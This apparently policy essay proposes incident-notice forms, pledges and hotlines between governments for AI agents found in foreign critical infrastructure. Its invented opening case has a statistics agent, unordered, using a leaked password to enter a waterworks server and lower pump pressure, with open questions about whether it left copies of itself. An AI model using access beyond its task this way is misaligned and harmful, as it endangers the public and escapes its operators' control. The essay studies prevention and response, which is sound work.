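In this invented example, a company in one country is training an agent to answer questions from public statistics. Asked about water use in a foreign city, the agent finds a password that a contractor left in a public software archive and uses it to log in to a maintenance server at the city's waterworks at 07:40. The company's monitoring raises an alarm at 09:10. Staff stop the agent at 09:16 and phone their government at 09:30. The government sends this notice at 10:05, 55 minutes after the alarm.

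| Field | Entry at 10:05 | What is missing, and when it could follow |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent run by a company in our country entered a maintenance server at your waterworks at 07:40. The company says it did not order this. | Why the agent went there: one day to several days |
| Credentials | The agent used the account "maint-07". Please disable it. | Where the password came from: hours. Whether the agent copied others: days |
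| Changes | The agent's log shows one command, lowering the target pressure at pumping station 4 from 5.2 to 4.6 bar. | Whether the command took effect: only the waterworks can tell. A complete list of changes: days |
| Stopping the agent | The company shut it down at 09:16 and cancelled its keys. | Whether it left files or copies of itself behind: hours to days |
| Whom to call | Direct numbers for a government duty officer and a company engineer, with an interpreter on the line | Nothing |
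| Next message | 14:00, even if we have learned nothing new | Nothing |

Every field has something in it within the hour, but the reason for the intrusion, which matters most to a suspicious government, is nearly blank. The fields that can be filled in early are the ones the waterworks needs to prevent damage. With the name of one account and the number of one pumping station, it can lock the account and restore the pressure before anyone has determined what the agent was doing.

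The notice also attributes its account to the company and does not call the event an accident, because after 55 minutes nobody knows that it was one. A rival would be less forgiving of a correction than Australia was when OpenAI revised its account of the Medicare intrusion, so in a first notice the sender should assert only what it has checked and mark the rest as unknown.

An hour is realistic only if the company notices the intrusion. A company whose monitoring is as poor as OpenAI's was in the Medicare case would not know to fill in the form, however well the governments designed it.

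If the waterworks notices first, its government can fill in the time, the account and the altered pressure, probably more accurately than the company could, because the waterworks can inspect its own equipment. The government can also report that staff have locked the account. But it doesn't know who ran the agent or why, so it has to ask the other government whether the agent is theirs and whether they can stop it.

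The other government could honestly answer "yes", "no" or "we do not know yet". In the first hour, "we do not know yet" is by far the most likely answer, because officials would have to call the country's AI companies to find out. They should not say "no" when they mean only that they have not ordered anything. A shared form could help by separating "our government did not order this" from "no company of ours is responsible".

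Such a form would suit only some of the agents an engineer might find. A spy agency that had hidden an agent would not send a notice, and if asked, it would deny everything or say nothing. The form can still help officials in the other state narrow the possibilities, because it separates owners who are willing to explain from those who are not.

### Pledges about particular agents

Some proposals would bar agents from the most dangerous systems. The one with the widest appeal is a pledge to keep autonomous agents out of nuclear command systems. A state making this pledge could be promising not to let agents make decisions in its own system, or not to send them into another state's. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covers part of the first promise. The idea behind the second predates AI agents. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that states agree not to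 hack one another's nuclear command systems.

Both sides would benefit from a pledge not to enter each other's nuclear command systems, because each would suffer if the other wrongly believed it was about to lose control of its own weapons. States could not verify that the pledge was being kept, but under it, an agent discovered in a missile-warning network could no longer pass as the routine spying that everyone tolerates.

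The pledge's clarity would also make honest mistakes more dangerous. Outsiders seldom know which civilian networks also serve nuclear forces, so an agent sent to spy on an ordinary telephone company could break the pledge without its operator knowing. The pledge needs a rule that a state must report an accidental entry and withdraw the agent as soon as it discovers the mistake. Reporting would be painful for a spy agency, but less so than having the victim discover the agent during a crisis.

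A broader pledge would bar all hidden agents from the operational technology of foreign power and water systems. It would close the gap in the UN norm, which does not clearly forbid silent access. It is unlikely to be adopted, because governments that regard their footholds as preparation for war or as a deterrent will not give them up for a promise they cannot check.

Ruhl's proposal that states announce new military AI systems in advance could reduce surprise at sea or in the air. It would do little for infrastructure, because a state is unlikely to announce a covert agent, and companies deploy the legitimate ones.

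It may be more useful for each government to make a narrower promise that, if another state identifies one of its companies' agents in critical infrastructure and asks for help, it will get the company to suspend the agent and preserve its records within, say, two hours. The requesting state can see whether the agent stops, so each request tests the promise. Nobody has to reveal secrets or admit fault. For this to work, the government needs legal power over the company and a staffed phone line, and the equipment must be able to return safely to conventional control.

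### False, leaked and unanswered notices

A state could misuse a channel meant for reporting accidents. It could hide an agent in a rival's grid and, if the rival found it, send a notice blaming a careless company. Brezhnev's message about Afghanistan shows that governments will use a hotline to deceive, but also that the recipient doesn't have to believe them.

The recipient can judge a notice partly by its timing. A dishonest state that sends one before the victim has found anything would lose its foothold, because the notice names the account and the equipment, and few spies would accept that. A state that sends a notice after the discovery loses almost nothing, so the notice deserves much less trust unless it comes with records that the recipient can check.

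A false excuse also becomes easier to detect when a state repeats it. Suppose that accidental strays reach control equipment in only one case out of fifty. If a state sends four notices and all the strays were accidental, the chance that three of the notices would concern control equipment is about one in 32,000. The one-in-fifty rate is again invented, and the calculation assumes that the accidents are independent. A single fault in one company's maintenance agent could cause the same pattern, so the recipient would want to know whether the same software was involved each time. Governments could keep a count like this only if they had a channel that recorded the notices in one place.

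Some fields in the notice raise more serious concerns about secrecy than others. To protect the waterworks, the notice needs an account name and a list of changes, both of which the waterworks' own government could find in the logs. It does not need the model's name or abilities, or how the company detected the intrusion. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

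The hardest item to handle is a new software flaw. If an agent broke in through a weakness in a widely used controller, the recipient's hackers would learn from the notice how to enter every other site that uses that controller, including sites in the sender's own country. This is a concern with China, where rules in force since 2021 require makers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The sender could tell the waterworks which machine to disconnect and withhold the details for a few days while the manufacturer prepares a fix. That would protect other sites but somewhat reduce trust, because the recipient would know that the sender was holding something back.

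The objection to hotlines with the most historical support is that Chinese officials, who did not pick up after a collision or a balloon incident, may not pick up after a blackout. Neither better technology nor another summit statement will change this. Regular practice might help a little. The operators of the Moscow line exchanged test messages every hour for decades, and a Chinese duty officer who had answered fifty routine notices about statistics websites might already have permission to answer the next one.

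States can also design the channel so that less depends on a reply. A written notice is useful even if nobody responds, because the recipient's engineers can lock the account and check the pump while their leaders decide what to say. But if the victim's government asks whether an agent is the rival's and hears nothing for twelve hours, it knows no more than before, and during a crisis it may treat the silence as an answer.
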